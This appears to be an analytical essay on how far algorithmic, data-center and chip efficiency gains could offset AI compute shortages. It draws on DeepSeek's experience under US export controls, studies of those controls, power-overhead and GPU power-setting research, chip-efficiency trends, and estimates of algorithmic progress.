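In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei praised the engineering of DeepSeek's V3 model but argued that its cost was roughly what anyone should have expected. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best US models from a year earlier, by about as much as halving the training cost would explain. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as those models.

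Amodei says that Anthropic spent "a few $10M's" to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models he compares with V3. If it spent $30 million, V3 was about 5 times cheaper, a smaller saving than his trend predicts. But his conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. He mentions that his team's 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress was only 1.68 times a year. At that rate, the trend would make V3 about 3.4 times cheaper, so V3 would be ahead of it. Amodei thinks progress has sped up a lot since 2020, and the older estimate also excludes better hardware, so the rate is likely well above 1.68. But V3 could still have been somewhat better than the trend.

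He also argues that DeepSeek wasn't very short of chips. He cites reports that it had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. V3's training run used about 4% of those chips. He concludes that export controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations and credits its talented engineers instead.

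Amodei had a stake in this question, because he wrote the essay to defend export controls, which would be harder to justify if they were making Chinese companies more efficient. The chip count is also uncertain. ChinaTalk attributes the 50,000 figure to a best guess by Patel, while DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s. According to more recent minutes of an investor meeting, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes as of July 2026. If they are accurate, DeepSeek was much more constrained in 2024 than Amodei believed.

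*How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* takes the opposite view, that DeepSeek needed more than its original stockpile of A100s to compete and that export controls forced it to find more efficient ways to train. Liang's comments give this some support. In a 2024 interview, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said that the company was studying new model structures to get more capability out of limited resources.

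But in the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computation as the best developers abroad to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data. Nearly two years after the controls began, the developers facing the shortage were still less efficient than those without one, though they may have been catching up from even further behind.

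The controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on communication between chips, and they may have made the whole company more careful with computation. But the largest saving in the Llama comparison came from a type of model that existed before the controls.

### Studies of the controls

One company's history can't show what would have happened without the restrictions. Comparing many researchers' work before and after them provides better evidence. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searching the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to saving computation or memory, such as model compression, efficient inference and running models on small devices. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers' output of these papers rose relative to that of American researchers.

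Induced innovation would produce this result, but general growth in Chinese research could too. Jin and colleagues compare numbers of papers, and they note that China's AI publishing has grown quickly. Popp avoided this problem by measuring energy patents as a share of all patents. The data on efficiency papers also begin in 2022, only three quarters before the controls, so it is hard to tell whether the Chinese numbers were already rising faster.

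Jin and colleagues have better evidence that Chinese developers turned to open software. They counted how often people copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four US policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Copying of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 copies a week per project in the group they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group. They inferred the country from the time of day, so activity elsewhere in Asia could count as Chinese. The copying shows that developers wanted tools they could control, but not that they made AI more efficient.

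The evidence from patents is more mixed. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies affected by US restrictions with unaffected ones. It finds that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields, while applications by Chinese inventors at home didn't fall significantly. It also suggests that Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents abroad because losing part of the US market gave them less reason to innovate, which would be an example of Acemoglu's market size effect.

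None of this work measures how much computation Chinese developers saved because of the controls. It can support, at most, the claim that their research shifted somewhat toward efficiency.

### The stock market's reaction

Investors initially took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips and less electricity. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Constellation Energy and Vistra, two large US power producers that investors had expected to profit from data centers, each lost at least a fifth of their value the same day.

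Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. He predicted that US companies would use DeepSeek's methods to train better models and would keep increasing their spending, because a more capable model was worth so much to them. This is a form of rebound, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper.

He was right about the direction, since the IEA reported a surge in data centers' electricity use in 2025. Reasoning models like R1 contributed to the demand for computing because they write long passages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Nobody knows how much power AI would have used if DeepSeek had never published its methods, so we can't tell from the surge whether cheaper models raised demand or just failed to stop it rising. But investors who sold power shares because they expected efficient models to reduce electricity use soon were wrong, at least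 through 2025.

### V4 and the gap with US developers

DeepSeek kept working on efficiency. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. The model has a new method for looking back over long texts, which compresses the stored information further and skips parts of it. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, would have needed, and 10% of the memory for keys and values. DeepSeek plans to use the savings to let models work on longer tasks and reason for longer. Some of V4's gains came from outside the company, since DeepSeek trained it with Muon, a method that other researchers had published in 2024.

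DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as V3. This is about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and a tenth of Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier model. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning DeepSeek did afterward, so the real total is higher.

DeepSeek has given two different estimates of how far behind the US frontier this left it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates from this that DeepSeek was 3 to 6 months behind. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reports that, according to the minutes of the investor meeting, DeepSeek trailed the leading US companies by 12 to 18 months and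 had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

In the minutes, Liang blames the gap almost entirely on computing. He says the largest AI models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the most advanced Chinese models use tens of billions. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, but Liang says it couldn't train a model that large even if it spent all of that money on computing. He was talking to investors, so he had a reason to describe DeepSeek's problem as one that money and chips could solve.

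In Momentum Asia's unofficial *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting*, Liang makes the case for induced innovation directly. He says that American companies haven't learned to keep costs down as well as DeepSeek because they don't have to. His view had changed considerably since 2024, when he estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computation, though he has the same incentive to flatter DeepSeek here.

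The figures in the minutes give a rough test of how much efficiency made up for missing chips. In the earlier example without a power cap, effective compute grew by a factor of 8.4 a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods but a twentieth of the leaders' computation would be about 17 months behind. A shorter lag would suggest that it got more out of each operation than the leaders did.

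| DeepSeek's lag | Gap in effective compute | Share of the 20-fold shortage made up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 82% |
| 6 months | 2.9 times | 64% |
| 12 months | 8.4 times | 29% |
| 18 months | 24 times | −7% |

DeepSeek's greater efficiency made up less than a third of its shortage, and possibly none of it, if the lag in the minutes is right, but most of it if the V4 figure is right. The larger lag is probably more accurate for overall capability, because the V4 figure of 3 to 6 months comes only from reasoning tests, and the same paper found that V4 was further behind on knowledge. Amodei also thought that V3 matched US models 7 to 10 months older, at a time when the US lead in chips was smaller.

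Neither figure can be read as the offset share for a power cap. DeepSeek could use ideas that better-supplied companies had already used computation to discover, and Amodei mentions reports that it also trained on the output of Western models, though he takes no position on whether they are true. Both would shorten its lag even if scarcity had not made it more efficient. On the other hand, DeepSeek publishes its methods, and when American companies adopt them, the gap stays the same even though the shortage has made everyone more efficient. Under a worldwide power cap, all developers would share in such discoveries, but none would have an unrestricted competitor to copy.

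## How much more computation can be drawn from each watt?

DeepSeek was short of chips, so its methods mostly saved computation. A developer short of electricity can also try to get more computation from each watt. Some ways of doing this are limited, because a building wastes only so much power and each saving can be made only once. Gains from chips multiply, because each generation improves on the last. A gain of 34% every year increases computation per watt more than fourfold in five years, while a one-time gain leaves it only 34% higher.

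### Where the power goes

Epoch AI's estimate that 41 of every 100 megawatts reach the GPUs combines three layers of overhead. At peak, the data center draws 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, a ratio known as PUE. The computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers alone, because it includes network switches and management machines. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as their GPUs. Multiplying the three gives 2.44 watts at the grid connection for each watt in a GPU. Out of 100 megawatts, cooling, lighting and electrical losses take about 29, the switches and management machines take 9, and the other parts of the servers take 22.

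GPUs can't work without connections and ordinary processors, so most of the potential savings outside the chips are in the first 29 megawatts. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports a lower figure for these losses from Nvidia vice president Rod Evans, who puts cooling, power distribution and conversion at 20% of a site's power, or a PUE of 1.25. He adds another 10% for wrongly configured racks, failures and restarts, and says the total can reach 40%. That 10% would not show up in PUE, because the computing equipment draws the power without doing useful work.

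Liquid cooling reduces the largest of these losses by carrying heat away from the chips through pipes, so the site needs less power for fans and chilled air. A study by Nvidia and Vertiv, which both sell equipment for liquid-cooled data centers, found that it raised a data center's energy efficiency by 15%, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Much of this gain would come even without a power shortage, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, produce too much heat for ordinary air cooling.

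Power delivery offers a smaller saving. Electricity arrives at about 34,500 volts, but chips need 12. Every conversion loses some energy as heat. Tony Harvey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Bloomberg that distribution accounts for about a third of a data center's losses, and that a system running on 800-volt direct current could probably cut this to less than 1%. If the building loses 20% of its power in total, as Evans says, the change would give the computers about 7% more power.

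The largest companies have already made some of these savings. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, the biggest past improvement came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms and into modern cloud data centers, which is where the major AI developers start. Average PUE has barely changed in six years, according to an industry survey cited in Tom's Hardware's *Software could be the easiest fix for hyperscalers' AI power squeeze*. The same article puts cooling at about 7% of electricity in an efficient site run by a large cloud company and more than 30% in a less efficient one. A cap would therefore push the less efficient operators to catch up, but no operator can get its PUE below 1.0.

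Operators can also leave less power in reserve. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Blackwell GB200 GPUs. Each main switchboard handles about 3 megawatts. Meta used to assign 2.5 of those to computing equipment but assigned 2.7 at this site, which is 8% more computing from the same supply. That left 300 kilowatts for cooling, which can briefly need more than planned on hot days, so little reserve remains.

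### Running more chips more slowly

A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy it uses each time a transistor switches rises with the square of the voltage. Slowing a chip down a little therefore reduces its power use by a larger percentage than its speed. An operator with plenty of chips but a fixed supply of power can get more computation from that power by running more of the chips at a lower speed.

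Ardestani and colleagues turn this into a calculation. If *p* is the power limit that Meta sets for each GPU, *f(p)* is the GPU's performance at that limit, and *g(p)* is the total power that the site has to supply for each GPU, then

total output = site power × *f(p)* / *g(p)*

The best setting is the one with the highest performance per watt. Setting *p* too low wastes power too, because *g(p)* includes each GPU's share of network equipment, fans and ordinary processors, which draw the same power however slowly the GPU runs. Lowering *p* far enough also slows memory. The GB200 can read its memory as fast at 1,000 watts as at its maximum of 1,200, but about 15% more slowly at 800. Meta found that its total output peaked with the GPUs at 80% of maximum power, or 960 watts.

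This formula doesn't include the price of a GPU. Meta already chooses its settings as though power were the only scarce resource, so a tighter power cap would give it no reason to change them.

Nvidia sells a simpler version of the same idea. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy et al., 2025) describes ready-made settings for its B200 chip that adjust the power limit, clock speed, memory and connections to suit a type of work. The paper reports energy savings of up to 15% with performance above 97%, and up to 13% more output from a site with limited power. The 15% and 13% figures are the best results among the applications tested, and all of the paper's authors work for Nvidia. The extra output also requires extra chips. If each chip draws 15% less power, a site needs about 18% more chips to use the power saved.

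The most efficient power limit depends on what the chips are doing. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Blackwell GPUs with limits between 300 and 600 watts. When a model was answering a single request, it generated about 48 tokens a second at any limit from 400 watts up, because it spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. At 300 watts, its speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400. But when the same system handled four new requests every second, 300 watts was the most efficient limit, by about 4%. An operator who applied one low limit to every workload could use more electricity for the same work.

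### Slowing down the chips that have to wait

Developers can also save energy during training. They often split a large model into consecutive stages that run on different chips. The stages are never perfectly equal, so chips with less to do finish early and wait for the others. Running them at full speed wastes energy. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Perseus, a program that measures how long each step takes at different clock speeds, works out which steps have time to spare, and slows those down with almost no delay to the training run.

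Perseus is often credited with saving 30%, but this was the best result under favorable conditions.

| Test | GPU energy saved |
|---|---|
| Real training of small models on A100 chips | 3–13% |
| Real training of small models on A40 chips | 16–29% |
| Emulated training of two models with about 175 billion parameters on A100s | 4–15% |
| The same two models, with one group of chips running 1.2 times slower than the rest | up to 30% |

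The small models had between 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. Chung and colleagues didn't have enough chips to train the large ones, so they measured individual layers and calculated the rest. Where they could check this method against real training, it underestimated the savings by about a fifth. The highest figure comes from a run in which one group of chips has fallen behind, so the other groups can slow down to match it.

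These percentages cover only the GPUs. Of every 100 megawatts at the site, 41 reach the GPUs, so a 13% saving would free about 5 megawatts, or 7 to 8 if cooling fell in proportion. Other methods also use the same idle time. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule, for example, fills gaps with useful calculations, which leaves less idle time for Perseus to exploit. However, Chung and colleagues expect larger percentage savings on newer chips, which have higher top speeds to slow down from.

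### What the one-off savings add up to

Suppose a data center cuts its PUE from 1.3 to 1.1. Its computers get 1.3/1.1 = 1.18 times as much power. If it also achieves Nvidia's best figure of 13% more output, the two gains multiply to about 1.34. (Adding Perseus would probably count some of the same savings twice, since it also works by slowing chips down.)

At the recent rate of doubling every year, power grows 1.34-fold in five months. If a cap stopped that growth, all of this work on buildings and settings would make up for the first five months of lost growth.

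The same gain offsets a smaller share of a larger shortage. On a logarithmic scale, it offsets 42% of a twofold shortfall but only 13% of a tenfold one. Even these figures overstate the effect of the shortage, since companies would have made some of the improvements without it.

### How fast chips improve

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of the long-run trend. It covers 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful for AI when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their power requirements by a factor of 2.0, which suggests that performance per watt grew by a factor of about 1.25 a year.

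Pilz and colleagues also estimated growth in performance per watt directly, at 1.34 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Rounding explains most of the difference between this estimate and the ratio of their growth rates for performance and power. Their more exact figure for power is a doubling every 13 months, or 1.9 times a year, which would make the ratio 1.32. The direct estimate is better to use, and it is close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware. Nearly all of the improvement came from new chips, and better buildings added less than 5% a year.

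Computers were becoming more energy efficient long before the current power shortage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that their efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterward, a gain of about 29% a year. GPUs improved at about the same rate over the 15 years before the paper. Chip designers had reason to save power even when electricity was plentiful, because heat limits how fast a chip can run. Most of the improvement in performance per watt would therefore have happened without the shortage.

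### Fewer bits, less data to move

A large part of the progress came from using shorter numbers. The work of multiplying two numbers grows with roughly the square of their length, as in long multiplication on paper, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. It also halves the data moved to and from memory.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reviewed the history of AI hardware's energy efficiency at a workshop in November 2024. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), he estimates that the hardware became 1,250 times more efficient between 2012 and 2024. He attributes the gains to better ways of representing numbers, which went from 32 bits to 4, rather than to smaller transistors.

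By the square rule, going from 32 bits to 4 would save a factor of 64. That leaves a factor of 20 over 12 years for everything else, or 28% a year. This rough calculation helps explain why Dally's figure implies growth of 81% a year while Pilz and colleagues found 34%. They measured every system at 16 bits, so their trend leaves out the savings from shorter numbers.

In practice, shorter numbers save less energy than the square rule predicts. Tom's Hardware reports a test in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba used a third less energy on problem-solving tasks with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. The square rule alone would give a saving of three-quarters, but it applies only to the multiplications, and the rest of the system uses energy too.

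Developers can't keep halving the length of numbers for much longer. Dally said that this method and a second one, building chips that do more work for each instruction, were "largely mined out". He still saw some potential in better number formats, but expected more from sparsity, or skipping calculations that have little effect on the answer. Training has more room left than inference, since it needs more precise numbers.

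Specialized circuits can also save power. Only part of a general-purpose chip does arithmetic, while the rest stores data and controls operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit multiplication as the multiplication itself requires. A chip built for a narrower purpose can avoid some of this overhead, but it may not suit the next kind of model developers want to run.

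Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 80 picojoules, enough for more than 500 calculations. Designers can save some of this energy by using each fetched number many times, stacking memory close to the processor, or sending data between chips as light. Ayar Labs, which makes optical connections, told the workshop that it had found a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency in experiments, but that manufacturers would need two or three more years before the technology could have much effect.

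The workshop's speakers disagreed about how much energy could be saved here. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data takes much more energy than computing, while Dally said that computation used most of the energy now that communication had improved. Both could be right for different kinds of work. Training can fetch a number once and use it many times, but a model writing an answer for a single user has to reread most of its active parameters for every token.

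Better memory and connections may already be helping inference more than standard measures show. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These are totals for all chips, not per-watt figures, but they suggest counting only operations per watt underestimates progress for companies that mostly serve users.

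### How far chips are from the physical limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient today's kind of chip could become. They started from the minimum energy needed to switch a transistor reliably, then estimated how many transistors each calculation must switch and how much energy it takes to charge the wires between them. The wires matter because their electrical properties have hardly improved in 15 years. For each quantity they chose a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the power supply, and they calculated the efficiency limit for many random combinations of values.

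The central estimate is about 200 times the H100's efficiency at the same number of bits, with a one-standard-deviation range of 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, chips would reach 200 times the H100's efficiency in about 2040, 18 years after the H100. They would reach 40 times in the mid-2030s.

Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover chips that calculate inside their memory, optical connections, analog circuits, or reversible computing, which recovers the energy that transistors normally release as heat. Sze and others at the workshop were working on the first two, and a breakthrough in either could allow progress beyond the limit. But progress could also slow well before 2040, because the limit is only the most that physics allows. Ho and colleagues cite an industry forecast that the spacing between transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers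 by 2037.

### Vendors' claims and other measurements

Estimates for current chips vary widely. Nvidia (2026) claims in a datasheet that its GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, delivers 25 times the performance of H100s at the same power. Nvidia projected this figure for a single task, in which a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters answers users in real time. The comparison is between the new rack and 65 racks of air-cooled H100s.

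Ardestani and colleagues found that the GB200 gave Meta only twice the H100's performance per watt. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of task. H100s usually come in groups of eight, so a very large model has to send a lot of data between groups over slower connections, while the GB200 rack links all 72 of its GPUs directly. Meta planned its site mainly around training, where these direct links matter less. Meta also has less reason to exaggerate because it buys these chips instead of selling them, although it based some of its planning on simulations. Doubling in the roughly two years between the H100 and Blackwell is a gain of about 41% a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend.

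A newer chip isn't always more efficient, at least at first. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compared the B200 with its successor, the B300, on programs that analyze images.

| Program | Images per joule, B200 | Images per joule, B300 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 5.11 | 5.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 8.8 | 2.9 |

The B300 was 11% more efficient on ViT-Large, which has a structure similar to a language model's. It was far worse on the other two models, which use an older design. On ConvNeXt-Base, it drew only 36% of its maximum power, which means it was idle much of the time. The paper's two possible explanations are software that wasn't ready for the new chip and delays in sending it work. If the software is the cause, updates may remove the disadvantage, but companies that install a new chip early may have to wait for some of its promised efficiency.

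The difference between 25 times and twice for closely related equipment shows how much performance per watt depends on which task the vendor picks, though Nvidia calls it "a metric that can't be gamed" in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Meta's figure and the long-run trend are much safer guides to how a power cap would affect AI development as a whole.

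### Replacing old chips when there is no new power

When power is plentiful, a company that buys new chips can keep its old ones running too. If its power is capped, it has to switch off old chips to make room for the new ones. Each unit of additional computation then costs more, because some of the new chips' work only replaces what the old ones did.

If a company replaces its old chips with new ones that do *k* times as much work with the same power, it pays for *k* units of computation but gains only *k* − 1. Each added unit therefore costs *k*/(*k* − 1) times as much as it would if the company had enough power to keep the old chips running. The table shows this ratio, assuming that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 each year.

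| Age of the chips replaced | Computation from new chips in the same power | Hardware cost per added unit, compared with a site that has spare power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.34 times | 3.9 times |
| 2 years | 1.80 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 years | 2.41 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 4.32 times | 1.3 times |

The 100-megawatt site described earlier holds about 51,000 H100s, which would earn about $1.1 billion a year at $2.40 an hour each, the highest rent that Patel reported. Replacing them with GB200s would double the site's computation and add another $1.1 billion a year if the price of computation stayed the same. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus had $7 billion of hardware for 300 megawatts, or $2.3 billion for every 100. At that cost, the added revenue would cover the new chips in a little over two years, not counting any work on the building.

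Replacing chips that were only a year old would cost the same $2.3 billion but add about $0.4 billion a year. That would take more than six years to pay off, longer than the five years a server is usually expected to last. A severe cap would raise the price of computation and shorten both payback periods, but companies would probably still wait two or three years between replacements.

The building can add a lot to the cost. According to Bloomberg, a standard rack in an older data center needs 25 to 40 kilowatts, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs needs around 150, and a rack of Rubin GPUs, the next generation, will eventually need about 300. A site with enough total power may still need new cabling and cooling because that power goes to so few racks. Meta used an existing air-cooled design but had to put two cooling racks beside every rack of GPUs.

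Some companies may already own better chips that they don't have the power to run. Elon Musk predicted in 2026 that the industry would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on". A company with such chips in storage would gain from replacing its oldest machines with them right away, since it has already paid for them.

### A cap would make the average chip older

When power doubles every year, better chips spread quickly because about half of all the chips in use are less than a year old. A cap on power would end this rapid spread, because most chips would be nearly new, with years of use left, and companies would have little reason to replace them soon.

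The next table compares the average performance per watt of all the chips in use in the two cases, relative to its level when the cap began. It assumes that power doubled every year before the cap, that the performance per watt of new chips grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, and that companies replace chips after exactly five years.

| Years since the cap | Power keeps doubling | Power stays flat |
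|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 4.32 | 4.32 |

After three years, the capped companies would have an eighth of the power they would have had without the cap, and would get only 60% as much computation from each watt. Their computation per watt would catch up in the fifth year, when the large group of chips from just before the cap wore out. So unless companies change their replacement schedule, a power cap would reduce computation per watt for several years.

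Replacing chips faster would prevent this loss but add little beyond that, and it would not make new chips improve faster. If companies replaced all their chips every two years, their average performance per watt would settle about 7% above that of an industry whose power kept doubling. Replacing them every year would raise the advantage to 22%, but few companies could justify the cost.

A shortage of power also creates demand for replacement chips. AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Replacing all their chips every two years would mean buying 15 gigawatts' worth a year, at a cost of about $350 billion at the Colossus price. If power had kept doubling, companies would have bought 30 gigawatts' worth in the first year and 60 in the second. Chip makers would sell fewer chips under the cap, but almost every customer would choose them for performance per watt.

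### What a shortage could speed up

Many customers already choose chips by how much computation they get from each watt. Ardestani and colleagues say that power limits AI more than the supply of chips does, and that Meta plans a site's power settings 6 to 12 months before a new chip goes on general sale. Nvidia tells customers that a data center's output within a fixed power budget determines its revenue. A cap on power would strengthen chip makers' existing incentive to improve efficiency.

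Chip designers still have some room to respond to a power shortage. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a GB200 up to 1,200, so designers have been using some of the extra power to make each chip faster. If power were much scarcer than silicon, they could design larger chips that ran at lower voltages, doing the same work with more transistors and less electricity. These chips would cost more to make, so their makers would need customers who couldn't simply buy more power.

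Any new chip design would take years to come into widespread use. Nvidia has promised more powerful chips about once a year, but development of each one starts long before it goes on sale, and Dally says that a new GPU then takes one or two years to make an impact. A cap that began today would probably have little effect on the design of chips in widespread use before 2029 or 2030, so until then companies would be choosing among chips designed without the cap in mind.

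Even slightly faster improvement would add up over time. If scarcity raised the yearly gain in chip efficiency from 34% to 40%, chips would be 1.24 times as efficient after five years as they would have been otherwise, nearly matching all the one-off savings in the earlier example. But if power would have doubled every year without the shortage, the shortfall would be a factor of 32 by then, and the better chips would offset only 6% of it.

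In the first two or three years, most of the gains caused by the cap would have to come from buildings, power settings and faster replacement of chips. If half of the 1.34-fold gain from buildings and settings, measured in logarithms, would have happened anyway, the cap would account for a gain of about 1.16-fold. The half is a guess and is probably too generous for the most efficient operators. That gain would make up 21% of a twofold shortfall and 7% of an eightfold one, if companies also replaced their chips early enough to keep the average from falling behind.

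## How far can better algorithms and data replace missing computation?

Better buildings and chips would offset only a small part of a large power shortfall, so the popular argument depends mostly on algorithms. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by plotting models' capability against the computation used to train them. If methods stay the same, the points form a rising line, because more computation produces better models. Better methods or data shift the line to the left, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. If reaching the same capability takes a third as much computation after a year, algorithmic progress is three times a year.

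### Two ways to measure the shift

The simpler method picks a level of capability and tracks the least computation any developer has needed to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, or standard tests, it found the models that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to measure how fast the requirement fell. The computation needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year according to a weighted average of these lines, and by a factor of 16 according to the median.

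Each line rests on only a few models, so one unusual model can greatly change the result. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, the saving over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. It is more likely that xAI trained its model less efficiently. One of MIRI's own lines gives a saving of 30,000 times a year, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

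The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra computation helps and *b* is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Knowing *k*, they could work out *b* for each leading model and see how fast it rose. Their average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of *e*^1.77, or about 6, each year.

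This result depends heavily on *k*. The team had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The Llama 2 data imply 4-fold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 data imply 20-fold.

An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also fitted an equation, using models from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result as the computation needed halving every 8.4 months, or falling by a factor of 2.7 a year, which is usually rounded to 3. The equation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But the companies that train the largest models may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of better methods.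 Anson Ho, who worked on the study, accepts that this could be a devastating problem and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

| Estimate | What it covers | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models' benchmark scores | 6 times | 1–50 times |
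| MIRI | Least computation needed for each score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2–200 times, around a forecast of 20 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | A personal guess covering all stages of training | 10 times | 2–50 times |

The last two ranges are the forecasters' own 80% intervals, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2 to 6 times, based on research from 2024. The estimates that use benchmarks could be too high if companies have trained their models specifically to do well on those tests. They could also be too low, because companies publish little about how much computation they use after pretraining, where many recent improvements have come from.

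### Catching up is easier than getting ahead

MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. These developers know the goal is possible, may know how others reached it, and can learn from others' models. One way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation.

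Someone had to train the teacher before the student, and the two models together took 103% of the teacher's computation. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the student's 3%, which makes distillation look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities without making new ones possible. If the best model so far took 10²⁵ operations to train, distillation could produce a similar model with fewer operations, but it wouldn't help anyone use the same 10²⁵ to train a better one.

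Progress at the frontier matters more than catch-up in determining how much a power cap would slow AI. A leading developer under a cap needs to train a more capable model than any that exists, with about as much computation as before. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates do not apply here. They matter more for governments that restrict training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering such limits, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

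Catch-up also makes models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about 3 times a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a skeptical essay whose author disclaims expertise in the field, argues that most of this comes from distilling ever-better large models into small ones. Some also comes from spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation needed to run a model tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times more on training it.

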